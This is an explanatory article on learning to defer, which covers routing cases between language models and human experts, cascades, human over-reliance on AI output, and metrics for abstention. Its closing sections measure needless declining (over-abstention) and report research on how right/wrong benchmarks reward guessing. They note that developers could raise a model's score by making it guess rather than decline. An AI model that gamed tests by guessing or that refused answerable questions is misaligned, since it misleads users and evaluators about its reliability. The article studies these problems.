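Learning to defer makes this comparison for every case. In the version by Mozannar and Sontag, if every mistake costs 1 and the person's time costs c per case, the classifier and the rejector should together minimise

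share of cases the model answers wrongly + share the person answers wrongly + c × share handed over

The best rule follows from looking at one case at a time. If the model answers, the expected loss is 1 − P(model right). If the person answers, it is 1 − P(person right) + c. The system should therefore hand over the case when

P(person right) − c ≥ P(model right)

The cost c of handing over a case is expressed as a fraction of the cost of a mistake. If a wrong answer costs the insurer £100 and the handler's time costs £6 per question, c is 0.06. Handing over case two then saves the equivalent of 0.15 − 0.06 = 0.09 mistakes, worth £9. If her time costs £20, the assistant should keep both cases.

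*Realizable H-Consistent and Bayes-Consistent Loss Functions for Learning to Defer* (2024) defines the penalty for deferring more generally, as a fixed amount β plus α if the person errs. The operator can then weight the person's mistakes differently from the model's. If the penalty is the same whether or not the person is right, the objective reduces to that of Chow's rule, and a threshold on the model's confidence is enough.

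An operator with a fixed number of referrals can rank the cases by P(person right) − P(model right) and refer them to a person from the top down, stopping when the referrals run out or the difference is no longer positive.

### Training the model and the rejector together

The objective counts mistakes, and a tiny change in a network's weights usually leaves that count the same, so training gets no hint of which way to go. Researchers therefore minimise a surrogate loss, a smooth function that stands in for the count. Mozannar and Sontag give the classifier one extra output, "defer", alongside its labels. The network turns its scores for all these options into probabilities that add up to 1. The loss on each training example is

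−ln p(right label) − [person right] × ln p(defer)

where [person right] is 1 if the person answered that example correctly and 0 otherwise. The first term rewards the network for choosing the right label. The second rewards it for deferring, but only on examples that the person got right. Suppose the network gives the right label 0.5, "defer" 0.3 and a wrong label 0.2. The loss is 0.69 if the person was wrong, and 0.69 + 1.20 = 1.90 (after rounding) if she was right. In the second case, training pushes up both the right label and "defer", which compete for the same total of 1.

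Mozannar and Sontag proved that this loss is consistent, meaning that with unlimited data and a flexible enough network, minimising it produces the same decisions as the rule above with c = 0. At the minimum, each label's output is its true probability divided by 1 + P(person right), and the output for "defer" is P(person right) divided by the same number. The table applies these formulas to the two cases, assuming the only possible answers are "covered" and "not covered" and the assistant leans towards "covered".

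| | "Covered" | "Not covered" | "Defer" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Case one | 0.40 | 0.27 | 0.33 |
| Case two | 0.41 | 0.10 | 0.49 |

The system chooses the option with the largest output, so it answers case one and hands over case two. A more general version of the loss accounts for the person's time by weighting each option by how much it saves compared with the worst option. With c = 0.06, the weight on "defer" when the person is right falls from 1 to 0.94.

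A simpler method trains the classifier as usual, trains a second model to predict whether the person will be right, and compares the two confidence scores. This is also consistent, but the classifier never learns to concentrate on the cases the person does badly, which matters when it is too simple to do well on every case. Mozannar and Sontag simulated a classifier that could draw only a straight boundary and two groups of cases, one of which the expert handled as well as anyone could. Over 200 trials, joint training was on average 6.4 percentage points more accurate than comparing scores, but only with a setting that made the classifier ignore examples the expert got right.

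The advantage of joint training over comparing scores nearly disappeared on a language task, labeling 24,783 tweets as hate speech, offensive language or neither. The classifier alone was right 89.5% of the time. In one test, a simulated expert correctly labeled 75% of tweets in African-American English and 90% of the others. With this expert, the system was right 92.9% of the time using joint training, 92.4% comparing scores, and 93.2% using a rejector given the expert's true accuracy.

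In the same experiment, the classifier alone wrongly flagged harmless tweets in African-American English 22.6 percentage points more often than other harmless tweets. For an expert who was equally accurate on both groups, the gap was 3 points. Combining the classifier and expert by comparing scores widened the gap to 44.9 points, and joint training did not do significantly better. An operator therefore has to check the combined system for unequal treatment, even if the people who take over are fair.

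Consistency is also a weaker guarantee than it seems, because real networks can represent only some functions. Mao, Mohri and Zhong (2025) report that even if some network of the chosen kind would make no mistakes together with the person, minimising this loss or several of its successors may not find it. Later losses fix this problem.

### Training only the router

Joint training suits a small classifier better than a large language model. In *Optimized Deferral for Imbalanced Settings*, Cortes, Mao and colleagues (2026) point out that retraining a language model along with the deferral rule can cost too much, and that its developers may have trained it on private data and released only the finished model. The two-stage form avoids both problems. Developers first train a predictor in the ordinary way, then train a separate function that assigns each case (*Theory and Algorithms for Learning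 with Multi-Class Abstention and Multi-Expert Deferral*, 2025).

In the second stage, the language model is simply one of the available experts, and only the router learns. With one model and one person, the router gives each a probability, and the two add up to 1. Its loss on an example is

−[model right] × ln p(model) − [person right] × ln p(person)

Training shifts the router towards the person if only the person was right, and towards an even split if both were right. Examples where both were wrong have no effect. When the training loss is at its minimum, the router gives the person a probability of P(person right) / (P(person right) + P(model right)), which is 45% in case one and 54% in case two. It therefore makes the same choices as the jointly trained system, without changing the language model.

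Cortes and colleagues found that when one expert is best for most cases, routers tend to underuse specialists who are better on a few, and end up only marginally better than a system that always uses that one expert. Some routers in Shi and colleagues' tests behaved similarly. "Optimized Deferral for Imbalanced Settings" proposes a remedy called MILD, which sets a separate margin for each expert, the amount by which the router's score for that expert should exceed the next best score. The researchers report improvements on images and on routing exam questions between language models, but the language experiment had no human experts.

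### Human answers are scarce

Training a router requires a set of questions, each with the correct answer, the model's answer and the person's answer. The model can answer them overnight, but a person who needs five minutes per question would take 83 hours, or about two working weeks, to answer 1,000.

Most of those answers teach the router little about whether to prefer the person or the model. In Shi and colleagues' data, exactly one of the two was right on about 28% of the questions. At that rate, 1,000 human answers yield about 280 examples that favour one side. Only about 130 of these favour the person, and the router has to learn from them what kind of question to hand over.

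Existing records are of limited help. An insurer's files, for example, usually contain the handler's decision but no independent check of it. If developers treat that decision as the right answer, they will conclude that the handler never makes mistakes. Her decisions are also a poor guide to how well a colleague who knows commercial policies better would do.

Mozannar and Sontag trained a deferral system using few human answers. They had crowd workers' labels for 5,000 photographs and none for another 50,000. They used the labeled photographs to train a model to predict whether a typical worker would err, then used its predictions in place of the missing worker data. The combined system was right on 96.3% of test photographs, compared with 95.2% for the simulated worker alone. Deciding when to defer by comparing separately trained confidence scores gave 95.1%, no better than sending every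 photograph to the worker. The workers were already accurate and the categories were as simple as "cat" and "horse", so legal or medical questions may need far more data.

The usual way to train a router to choose among several experts is to query every expert on every training example. DeSalvo, Mohri and colleagues (2025), in *Budgeted Multiple-Expert Deferral*, query at most one expert per example. Their algorithm keeps a set of candidate routers that fit the answers so far. For each example, it picks an expert at random and is more likely to query that expert when the candidates' losses for it differ more. If the losses hardly differ, the expert's answer would not help to choose between the candidates.

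To avoid bias, the algorithm gives more weight to answers it was unlikely to request. If it had a one-in-five chance of picking an expert and then a one-in-two chance of asking, that expert's answer counts ten times. On ten datasets, the method was about as accurate as asking every expert, with fewer than 40% of the queries. With 26 experts, asking at most one per example already limits queries to 4% of the number needed to ask them all.

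The saving applies only to training. Once the router is in use, it can still send a specialist more cases than she can read. DeSalvo and colleagues also used simulated experts, each always right about one category and guessing on the rest. They did not test any language tasks. Real specialists' expertise overlaps more, which may make it harder to learn which one to ask.

### When the queue grows

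The rule assigns a fixed penalty to using the person's time, but each case an operator hands over also delays the others. *To Defer or Not to Defer?* (Saketos, Réveillard and colleagues, 2026) lets the penalty depend on the queue. In its main experiments, the penalty was 1 for a wrong answer, 0.25 for a review, and 0.03 per round for each waiting case. One new question arrived per round, and the experts had a 35% chance of finishing a case in that time, so they could not review every question.

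The best policy hands a question to a person if the model's chance of error exceeds the total penalty for adding the question to the queue. If reviews were instant, that penalty would be 0.25, so the model would hand over any question on which its confidence was below 75%. With slower experts and an empty queue, the paper's formula puts this threshold at 69% at most. If four cases are already waiting, a new one will spend about 13 rounds in the queue on average, which adds 0.40 to the 0.25 penalty and lowers the threshold to 35% at most. When the queue reaches its limit of eight cases, the model has to answer every new question itself.

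These thresholds apply to the model's real accuracy, which the system may have to estimate while in use. It gets feedback on an answer only if it hands the question over, and only after the experts review it. If the first few reviews happen to make the model look more accurate than it is, the system stops asking for reviews and never gets the feedback needed to correct its estimate.

Saketos and colleagues avoid this with an algorithm, KL-PBD, that uses a cautious lower estimate of the model's accuracy at each level of confidence. When there is little evidence, the estimate is low, so the system sends more cases for review. As evidence builds, the estimate approaches the true accuracy.

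A simulation of 100,000 questions with two small Qwen models measured confidence by the agreement among 20 answers. On medical exam questions, agreement was a poor guide to correctness. Even when all 20 answers agreed, the larger model was right only 79% of the time and the smaller one 68%. A policy that took agreement at face value had 20 to 65 times as much excess loss over the best possible policy as a more aggressive version of KL-PBD did. On mathematics, where agreement was informative, the face-value policy did about as well as the original KL-PBD.

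The experts in this simulation were always right. If experts make mistakes, their reviews of doubtful answers may be wrong, and the system will then learn something false about the model. People may also hurry as the queue grows, which the queueing model leaves out.

### When people get tired

A person's accuracy can change within a day. *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* (Mou, Wynn and Nalisnick, 2026) cites a study of 197 radiologists reading mammograms. The radiologists' specificity, the share of healthy patients they correctly cleared, was 82.7% in the early morning and 71.7% in the late morning. If the claims handler's chance of getting case two right falls from 95% to 78% by the end of her shift, the assistant should keep the case, since its own chance is 80%.

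The rule is the same, but P(person right) now depends on the time. Mou and colleagues tested two ways to estimate it. One trains a separate "defer" output for each position in the sequence of cases, such as the thirtieth image of a session. The other uses a recurrent network, which carries information from one case to the next and takes as input whether the expert was right on her last case.

The table gives the accuracy of both methods and of an ordinary system that ignores time, on the collection of tweets that Mozannar and Sontag used. The experts were simulated, and the figures are percentages averaged over sequences of ten tweets.

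| How the expert's accuracy changes | Ignores time | Separate output per position | Recurrent network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steady decline | 90.7 | 91.6 | 92.1 |
| Warm-up, then fatigue | 91.1 | 92.4 | 92.5 |
| Improvement with practice | 93.0 | 93.4 | 93.9 |

On photographs, the researchers also replayed three crowd workers' real answers in their original order. The recurrent network scored 3.8, 1.8 and 0.8 points higher than the ordinary system, though with 200 answers per worker the smallest gain could be due to chance. On chest X-rays, the network raised the average AUROC from 0.79 to 0.84, but the researchers had deliberately exaggerated the simulated radiologist's fatigue to make the difference between the methods larger.

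Most of the gain came from knowing the expert's usual pattern. When the researchers withheld all information about the expert's recent results on the photographs, accuracy fell by at most 0.36 points. An operator whose reviewers tire predictably may get much of the benefit by tracking only time, not each person's errors. This is also kinder to the reviewers, since Mou and colleagues warn that employers could use records of errors to monitor them. Recent results became more useful when the expert departed from her usual pattern, but a system that has stopped sending her cases gets no new results to show whether she has recovered.

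### Trying a stronger model first

Before sending a question to a person, a system can try other models. A cascade arranges language models from cheap and weak to expensive and strong. The first model answers if its confidence passes a threshold, and otherwise the question moves to the next. *From Deferral to Learning* (Wu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes the standard form, in which the last model discards any question it is still unsure about. An operator can send those questions to a person instead. The person then sees fewer but harder questions. A cascade does not catch confident wrong answers, because it passes on only the questions a model is unsure about.

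*Trust or Escalate* (2025), by Jung and colleagues, applies this to model judges, which are language models that assess other models' answers in place of human raters. A judge that is not confident enough escalates the case to a stronger one. According to Wu and colleagues, the method uses marked examples to set each threshold so that, with high probability, the selective error stays below a chosen limit. It starts at 0.999 and lowers the threshold in small steps. At each step, it calculates the highest error rate that is plausible given the number of mistakes observed, and the threshold qualifies if that rate is within the limit.

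To show with 90% confidence that the error rate is at most 10%, 22 judgements without a mistake are enough, or 38 with one mistake. The cascade reduced use of the strongest model by up to 82.5%. This figure measures savings in computing, not how much human work remains or how well people would judge the cases where even the strongest model has low confidence.

An ordinary cascade also sends the stronger model the same kind of problem repeatedly. Wu and colleagues have the stronger model write a general strategy whenever it solves a problem, and give the weaker model the strategies from the most similar earlier problems. In tests with GPT-3.5 Turbo and Gemini 2.0 Flash, this cut calls to the stronger model by up to 48%. An insurer could try the same with a handler's explanations, so that she doesn't have to answer the same question about flood cover every week. However, the experiments involved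 no people.

Researchers who label text must also choose between a model and a person. *CoAnnotating* (2023) divides the work between people and language models according to how uncertain the model is. By the rule above, this is right only if annotators do better than the model on the texts where it is uncertain. If those texts are ambiguous, two annotators may disagree about them too, and the budget would be better spent elsewhere.

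### Failing fast

"Fail Fast, or Ask" adds a person to a cascade of models. Zellinger and Thomson wanted to shorten the wait for reasoning models, which took 68 to 126 seconds per problem on 500 hard mathematics problems. They put a faster model in front, Llama 3.1 405B, which took 12 seconds but got 31% of the problems wrong. The system uses P(True), Llama's estimate that its answer is right, to choose among three actions. If the estimate is high, the system returns Llama's answer. If it is moderate, the problem goes to the reasoning model, which can still defer to a person if its reasoning runs too long. If it is very low, the problem goes straight to the person, which the researchers call failing fast.

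In the table, Llama handled half the problems without the reasoning model, either answering them or sending them to the person. Accuracy covers only the problems the models answered, and is averaged over cases where the person received between 0% and 20% of the problems.

| Reasoning model | Accuracy alone (%) | Accuracy with Llama in front (%) | Change in waiting time (%) | Change in cost (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
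| DeepSeek-R1 | 96 | 93 | −26 | −36 |
| Qwen3 235B-A22B | 99 | 96 | −28 | −2 |
| o3 | 96 | 94 | −13 | −15 |

For Qwen3, the seemingly small fall in accuracy means about four times as many errors. The system had to hand 15% to 20% of the problems to the person to bring the error below that of the reasoning model alone. It also saved less time than expected from the models' average times. DeepSeek-R1 took 90 seconds on average, so trying Llama first and passing half the problems to DeepSeek-R1 should take 12 + 45 = 57 seconds, a saving of 36%. The actual saving was 26%, because the problems Llama passes on are harder than average and take the reasoning model longer.

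Failing fast also uses the person's time on problems the stronger model could have solved. DeepSeek-R1 got only 6% of the problems wrong, so it must have solved at least four in five of those Llama missed. Sending a problem to the person merely because Llama is unsure has the same flaw as the threshold in case one. It doesn't compare Llama with either the person or the stronger model.

When Qwen3 deferred 7.5% of the problems in the simpler system, without Llama, the person received 38. Qwen3 had got roughly nine of these wrong and the other 29 right, so the person has to solve more than three-quarters of them to match the model, and they are among the hardest in the set. Zellinger and Thomson doubt that adapting a trillion-parameter model to one person is practical. They suggest choosing a person who makes few errors on the difficult questions, since her average over all questions is a poor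 guide to how she will do on the ones she receives.

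## Helping the person who takes over a case

The person's chance of being right depends partly on what the system shows her, though routing rules compare it with the model's as if it were fixed before the case arrives. When the claims handler opens the question about the flooded cellar, she may see only the customer's message, or she may also see the relevant policy clauses or the assistant's draft answer with its reasons. A draft saves her time, but the cases that reach her are the ones where the assistant's drafts are most likely to be wrong.

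### Over-reliance

A person over-relies on a system when she accepts output that is wrong. *I'm Not Sure, But* (Kim, Liao and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a lawyer who filed a brief in 2023 citing court opinions that ChatGPT had made up. The opposite fault, under-reliance, is to disregard output that is right. To measure over-reliance, researchers count how often people agree with wrong answers, and also check whether people who see the output do worse where it is wrong than people who don't see it. They need this comparison because some people would have made the same mistake alone.

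*Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025) found that explanations made people rely more on a model's answers, whether they were right or wrong. A model can write fluent reasons for either, and agreeing takes less effort than checking. But people relied less on a wrong answer when they noticed inconsistencies in its explanation. Clickable sources, by contrast, increased reliance on right answers and reduced it on wrong ones.

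Confidence scores can mislead people even when they are well calibrated. If the assistant shows a verdict with 60% confidence on each of 100 cases, someone who always follows it will get about 60 right, even if she would have got 70 right alone. She can tell from the score that the verdict is often wrong, but not in which cases.

### Nine ways to help a fact-checker

The fullest test of such help is Google DeepMind's *Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025), in which people and a model judged whether 1,918 sentences were accurate. The sentences came from replies that Google's chat assistant had given real users in late 2023 and early 2024. Three trained fact-checkers had judged each sentence, and their majority verdict was the answer key.

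The model was a version of Gemini 1.5 Pro trained for this task. It split a sentence into separate claims, searched the web, selected quotes, explained whether they supported each claim, and gave a verdict. The researchers ran it 50 times per sentence, discarded badly formatted results and took the most common verdict. Its confidence was the share of the remaining runs that agreed with this verdict.

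The model was right on 87.7% of the sentences. Crowd workers who did their own research were right 75.1% of the time individually, and their majority verdict was right 80.6% of the time. But on the 280 sentences where the model's confidence was 62% or lower, the majority verdict was right 71.3% of the time and the model only 60.5%. Using the majority verdict for those 280 sentences and the model's for the rest raised overall accuracy to 89.3%. The gain is small because those sentences make up only 15% of the set.

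The researchers then gave the low-confidence sentences to ten separate groups of about 72 people each. One group worked without help, and each of the others saw a different selection of the model's output. The table shows the percentage of the 280 sentences that individual raters judged correctly.

| What the raters saw | All 280 sentences | Where the model was right | Where the model was wrong |
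|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing from the model | 67.3 | 71.3 | 61.5 |
| Search results and selected quotes | 73.3 | 79.3 | 64.0 |
| Search results, quotes, reasoning and verdict | 69.8 | 86 | about 45 (calculated from the rest of the row) |

Search results with quotes were the only form of help that clearly raised overall accuracy. They helped when the model was right and did no harm when it was wrong. Raters who also saw the reasoning and the verdict tended to follow the model whether it was right or wrong, so they lost on some sentences most of what they gained on others. Shi and colleagues later found, similarly, that raters who saw suggested answers corrected fewer of the model's errors than unaided raters did.

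Raters also over-relied on the model when they saw its verdict and a confidence score without its reasoning. When they saw only the verdict, their accuracy on cases the model got wrong fell by an amount small enough to be due to chance. The model's quotes were useful even though its verdicts were less accurate than the raters' own. The results suggest that the model often found the right web page but drew the wrong conclusion from it.

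Two other forms of help made little difference. Search results without selected quotes left accuracy at 68.7%. In a "debate", raters saw two outputs that argued for opposite verdicts. This avoided over-reliance, but accuracy was 64.9%, no better than without help. Jain and colleagues suspect that raters ignored the text because there was so much of it.

Warnings and bonuses did not prevent raters from over-relying on the model. The researchers warned raters in several places in the instructions that the model's output could be misleading. In a further test, they doubled the hourly pay of anyone who got at least 80% of their ratings right. Unaided raters offered this bonus scored 67.1% on the sentences that the model got wrong, compared with 61.4% without it. But raters who saw the model's reasoning and verdict still did much worse on those sentences than unaided raters with the same bonus.

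Finally, the researchers collected more ratings from people who saw the search results and quotes. The majority rating was right on 84.5% of the 280 sentences, which brought the accuracy of the whole system to 91.3%.

### What practice did to the gain

The 91.3% probably overstates what the quotes contributed. Jain and colleagues opened that last round to everyone who had taken part before, and compared the results with those of unaided raters from the first round, most of whom had less practice. In a later round with practised raters, unaided individuals scored 82.7% on the full set, up from 75.1%. Their majority verdict reached 85.8%, but that improvement is less certain because the paper gives the first-round figure as 80.6% in one place and 84.7% in another.

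With practised raters, the combined system scored 90.3% when they worked unaided and 90.5% when they saw the quotes, a gain of 0.2 points compared with 2 points in the earlier comparison. Sending the doubtful sentences to people still helped, adding 2.6 points to the model's own score. But showing raters the full output with its confidence now lowered their individual accuracy on the 280 sentences from 74.1% to 70.0%. An experienced claims handler is more like these practised raters than the beginners, so she may gain less from help than a first trial suggests.

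Jain and colleagues also acknowledge that they chose the 62% threshold on the same sentences they used to measure the result. It was among the thresholds with the highest accuracy, so part of its advantage may be luck. A range of other thresholds also beat the model alone, so the gain is probably not all luck. The later rounds can't show how much luck contributed, because they reused the same sentences.

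### Telling people that the model deferred

A system can also hand over a case with only a notice that the model has deferred. Bondi, Koster and colleagues (2021), in *Role of Human-AI Interaction in Selective Prediction*, tested this with photographs from motion-triggered cameras in the Serengeti. They asked 198 people whether each photograph showed an animal. A model had deferred on all 80 photographs, and the researchers chose them so that its prediction was right on exactly half.

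Each person saw 20 photographs with no message, 20 with a notice that the model had deferred, 20 with the model's prediction, and 20 with both. The notice alone raised accuracy from 58.4% to 61.9%. Showing the prediction lowered accuracy from 60.2% to 57.8%, averaged over photographs with and without the notice.

Without the notice, the prediction raised accuracy by 5.1 points on photographs the model got right and lowered it by 8.7 points on those the model got wrong. Bondi and colleagues attribute the difference to the mistakes that people and the model share. Without any message, people already agreed with the model on 69.6% of the photographs it got right but only 44.9% of those it got wrong, so a wrong prediction could change more answers. People were also more likely to follow the prediction when they were unsure.

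The researchers believe the notice made people expect a difficult photograph and concentrate harder, but they did not measure how long people took. They also doubt that their results will hold for other data or for people with more expertise.

A study of hospital clinicians gives reason for that doubt. In *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall*, Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2025) gave 259 clinicians written cases of acute respiratory failure. Its three common causes, pneumonia, heart failure and chronic obstructive pulmonary disease, need different treatments, and a patient can have several at once. A model scored all three causes for every patient. One group saw all the scores. For the other group, the researchers replaced every wrong prediction, and a few right ones, with the message "the model defers to you".

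The table covers only the predictions that the second group did not see, and the figures are percentages.

| What the clinicians saw | Right treatment decisions | Needed treatments missed | Unneeded treatments given |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 62 | 31 | 40 |
| The model's predictions, nearly all wrong | 50 | 41 | 55 |
| The message that the model defers | 55 | 42 | 41 |

Hiding the wrong predictions stopped the overtreatment they had caused, but clinicians still missed more needed treatments than they did without AI. This happened even though every clinician in this group had confirmed, before seeing any of the model's output, that the message expressed no opinion, and the survey asked them to rate the likelihood of all three causes for each patient. Clinicians may still have read the message as a sign that the patient did not have the disease. The diagnoses that remained on screen may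 also have drawn attention away from the hidden one.

Missed treatments rose by 13 points among clinicians who had never used such a tool and by 2 points among those who had. The experienced group also included more physicians and more men, so experience may not explain the difference. The cases without AI always came first, so the order may have affected the results, and the difference between 62% and 55% could be due to chance. Jabbour and colleagues point out that missing a treatment for this condition may do more harm than giving an unneeded one.

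The claims handler's position is more like the clinicians' than like that of the people who judged photographs. If the assistant decides on the damage to the carpet and the boiler but not the wall, she may take the omission to mean that the wall is not covered.

These results also affect estimates of the benefit of deferral. Most simulations take answers that people gave without any AI and insert them wherever the model defers. In the hospital study, this method would have put the rate of missed treatments at 31%, when the actual rate was 42%.

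### "I'm not sure, but"

A chat assistant can hedge a doubtful answer instead of withholding it. Kim and colleagues tested this with 404 people who answered eight yes-or-no medical questions. Some saw answers from Microsoft's Copilot in Bing, four of which were correct. For two groups, the researchers added a hedge to half of the answers, chosen at random. All participants could search the web.

| What participants saw | Agreed with the AI's answer (%) | Answered correctly (%) | Willingness to use the system (1 to 5) |
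|---|---|---|---|
| Plain answers | 80.9 | 63.9 | 3.25 |
| Half with "I'm not sure, but" or similar | 74.8 | 72.8 | 2.91 |
| Half with "It's not clear, but" or similar | 77.6 | 67.9 | 3.36 |
| No AI | 58.4 | 74.2 | – |

First-person hedges raised people's accuracy by 9 points, mainly because people accepted fewer wrong answers. They also made people less willing to use the system. The impersonal hedge had a smaller effect on accuracy, which could be due to chance. Even with first-person hedges, people did no better than those without AI, who also took less time (1.6 minutes per question, versus about 2.1). The assistant was right only half the time, so this comparison is weak evidence about more accurate assistants.

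Because the hedges were random, they carried no information about which answers were wrong. Kim and colleagues found that people in the first-person group searched the web for 34% of the hedged answers and 23% of the plain ones, but accuracy was almost the same on both, at 76% and 74%. The hedges may have made people more careful with every answer. Hedges that appear mainly on wrong answers might help more, but the experiment did not test this.

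Small differences in wording can have a large effect on how often people rely on an answer. *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024) found that people relied on answers introduced by "I'm not sure, maybe it's" 4% of the time, compared with 52% for "I'm pretty sure it's" and 84% for "I'm pretty confident it's". A handler who reads a draft beginning with "I'm pretty confident" may not treat it as doubtful, even though the system sent it to her because its score was low.

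### Guided deferral

Strong, Men and Noble (2025), in *Trustworthy and Practical AI for Healthcare*, built a system that hands over a case with something like a colleague's opinion and the reasons for it. A language model reads the written report of a lower-back scan and estimates the probability that a particular passage for the nerves is too narrow. If the estimate is far enough from 50%, the system records the result itself. Otherwise, it sends the case to a clinician.

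With each case, the clinician receives the model's probability (for example, 60%), its best reason to think the patient has the disorder, and its best reason to think otherwise. The model needs only about 6 gigabytes of memory, so a hospital can run it on its own modest hardware instead of sending its reports to an outside company.

Strong and colleagues tried the guidance on 20 researchers who had biomedical backgrounds but did not specialize in the spine. The researchers judged the 30 cases, out of 540, on which the model was least certain. They answered each case on their own first. They saw the guidance only if their answer differed from the model's, and they could then change their answer.

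All 20 became more accurate with the guidance, and on average they did better than either they or the model did alone. Whether they changed their minds depended on whether the model was right, so they were not simply following it.

In this design the person acts as the router. When she and the model disagree on a yes-or-no question, exactly one of them is right, and she has to work out which. At best she is as accurate as a perfect router. She cannot correct mistakes she shares with the model, because the system shows her guidance only when they disagree.

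The pilot does not show how much the two reasons contributed, because everyone who learned that the model disagreed also saw the reasons. Learning of the disagreement may by itself have prompted people to reread the report. Clinicians who know the spine well might also gain less, as the experienced fact-checkers did.

### What to show, when, and at what cost

The first decision in designing the claims handler's screen is whether to show the assistant's answer. That answer tends to be weak on deferred cases, because the system is designed to defer the cases the assistant handles poorly. Showing it at the outset lowered accuracy on the Serengeti photographs and brought no clear gain in fact-checking. Showing it makes more sense when the assistant is more accurate than the handler even on deferred cases, but then the system should usually not have deferred them.

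The assistant's answer may be more useful if the handler sees it after giving her own. Jain and colleagues cite earlier research in which asking for a first decision before showing the AI's advice reduced over-reliance, and the guided deferral pilot used this order. However, she then has to do the whole job before she gets any help. A compromise is to show her the evidence at the start and reveal the assistant's answer only if hers differs. None of these experiments tested that combination, or compared showing the answer before and after the handler's decision on the same cases.

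The best-supported form of evidence is a short, exact quotation with a link to its source. But the choice of quotations can still reveal the assistant's verdict. If the screen for the flooded cellar claim shows only the clause that excludes floods, the handler can guess that the assistant meant to reject the claim. The screen should also show the clause that covers burst pipes and the customer's account of where the water came from.

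Every form of help slowed the fact-checkers, and search results without selected quotes slowed them most. Raters who saw the quotes completed about 15 ratings an hour, or one every four minutes. At that rate, a majority vote of five raters takes about 20 minutes of paid work per sentence, which is reasonable for an insurance claim but not for a quiz answer.

The quotes raised less practised raters' individual accuracy by 6 points. If a mistake costs the insurer £100, that gain is worth £6 a case, which pays for 12 extra minutes of a handler's time at £30 an hour. With practised raters, the gain was about 1.4 points on the 280 sentences that people judged (0.2 points on the full set), which could be due to chance. Even if it is real, it is worth only about £1.40 a case, which pays for less than three minutes. An insurer can check this for its own staff by withholding the help in a random share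 of cases and comparing handlers' accuracy and speed with and without it.

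## Testing whether a model declines when it should

An insurer that has set a threshold for its assistant, or trained it to say "I don't know", still has to test whether the assistant declines the right questions. Accuracy, the share of all questions that a model answers correctly, is little help because it counts a declined question the same as a wrong answer.

### Measures of declining

Suppose a test has 100 questions, 40 of which have no answer. An assistant declines 30 of those 40 and 6 of the other 60.

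| Measure | Meaning | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Abstention recall | Share of the questions it should decline that it does decline | 30/40 = 75% |
| Abstention precision | Share of its declines that were right | 30/36 = 83% |
| Over-abstention rate | Share of the answerable questions that it declines | 6/60 = 10% |

The F1 score for abstaining combines the first two as 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall), which here is 0.79.

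Precision depends heavily on the share of questions that have no answer. If only 40 of 1,000 questions from real customers have no answer, the same assistant rightly declines 30 of them and wrongly declines 96 of the other 960. Its recall and over-abstention rate are unchanged, but its precision falls from 83% to 24%. High precision on a test full of unanswerable questions therefore does not guarantee that customers will rarely get a needless "I don't know".

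The over-abstention rate in the table is also too high, because it counts declined questions that the model would have got wrong. Testers can count these by asking the six questions again and telling the model that it must answer. If it gets two right, only those two declines deprived a customer of a good answer, and the other four prevented mistakes.

When a system gives a confidence score with every answer, testers can assess all thresholds at once by calculating the area under the curve of selective error against coverage. A simple way to do this is to sort the answers from most to least confident, calculate the selective error after each one, and average the results. For the ten answers of the imaginary assistant in the first section, the average is 19%. A perfect ranking of the same six right and four wrong answers would give 11%, and a random order about 40%.

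The area also shrinks when a model makes fewer mistakes. A model that is right 90% of the time gets an area of about 10% even with random confidence scores, which is lower than the first assistant's area with perfect scores. The area is therefore best for comparing different confidence scores for the same answers. It doesn't work for a model that writes "I don't know" without giving a score, since such a model provides only one point on the curve.

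### Penalties for wrong answers

To give a whole model a single score, we have to decide how bad a wrong answer is. The table compares two invented models on 100 questions.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 50 | 45 |
| Wrong | 40 | 5 |
| Declined | 10 | 50 |
| Accuracy | 50% | 45% |
| Selective error | 44% | 10% |
| Right minus wrong | 10 | 40 |

Model A is more accurate, but model B scores much higher if each mistake cancels one right answer. If a right answer earns one point and a mistake loses k points, A scores 50 − 40k and B scores 45 − 5k, so they tie at k = 1/7. B is the better choice for anyone who thinks a mistake should lose more than a seventh of a point.

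On a test that reports only accuracy, B's developers could raise its score above A's without teaching it anything. If B guessed on the 50 questions it now declines and got six right, its accuracy would rise to 51%.

### Why right/wrong grading rewards guessing

Kalai and colleagues argue that hallucinations persist after the training that should remove them because models are tested in ways that give credit only for right answers. They prove that declining is never the best response on such a test, just as it is never the best response under a right/wrong reward in training.

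"Why Language Models Hallucinate" reviews ten widely used benchmarks, including MMLU-Pro, SWE-bench and Humanity's Last Exam. Nine of them grade answers as right or wrong and give no credit for "I don't know". In the tenth, WildBench, a language model rates replies from 1 to 10, and an honest "I don't know" may get a lower rating than a passable reply that contains invented facts.

Kalai and colleagues argue that adding one more hallucination test would do little to reduce the incentive to guess, because a developer who stops a model from guessing still loses points on all the other tests. Web search doesn't remove the incentive either, since a model still scores better by guessing whenever the search finds nothing.

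In OpenAI's announcement of the work, Kalai and colleagues compare two of the company's small reasoning models on SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions. The figures are percentages of all questions, except in the selective error row, and the last two rows can be calculated from the others.

| | gpt-5-thinking-mini | o4-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 22 | 24 |
| Wrong | 26 | 75 |
| Declined | 52 | 1 |
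| Selective error | 54 | 76 |
| Right minus wrong | −4 | −51 |

The older model, o4-mini, answered nearly every question. Its accuracy was two percentage points higher than the newer model's, but it gave almost three times as many wrong answers. The newer model scores higher once the penalty for a wrong answer exceeds 4% of the credit for a right one. But the newer model was not very cautious either. More than half of its answers were wrong, so if each wrong answer cancels a right one, it would have scored higher by declining every question.

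The table compares two different models, so it can't show by itself that o4-mini leads because it guesses. *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026) reports a later experiment that suggests guessing is the reason. When the questions stated how errors would be scored, the newer model became the more accurate of the two.

### Stating the penalty in the question

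Kalai and colleagues propose stating the scoring rule in the question. For example, the instruction could be to answer only if more than 75% confident, because a mistake loses 3 points, a right answer earns 1 and "I don't know" earns 0. For a confidence target t, the penalty is t/(1 − t). This is the rule for setting a threshold from the penalty, solved for the penalty instead. With a target of 0, mistakes lose no points, so the test measures ordinary accuracy and the instruction is to make a best guess.

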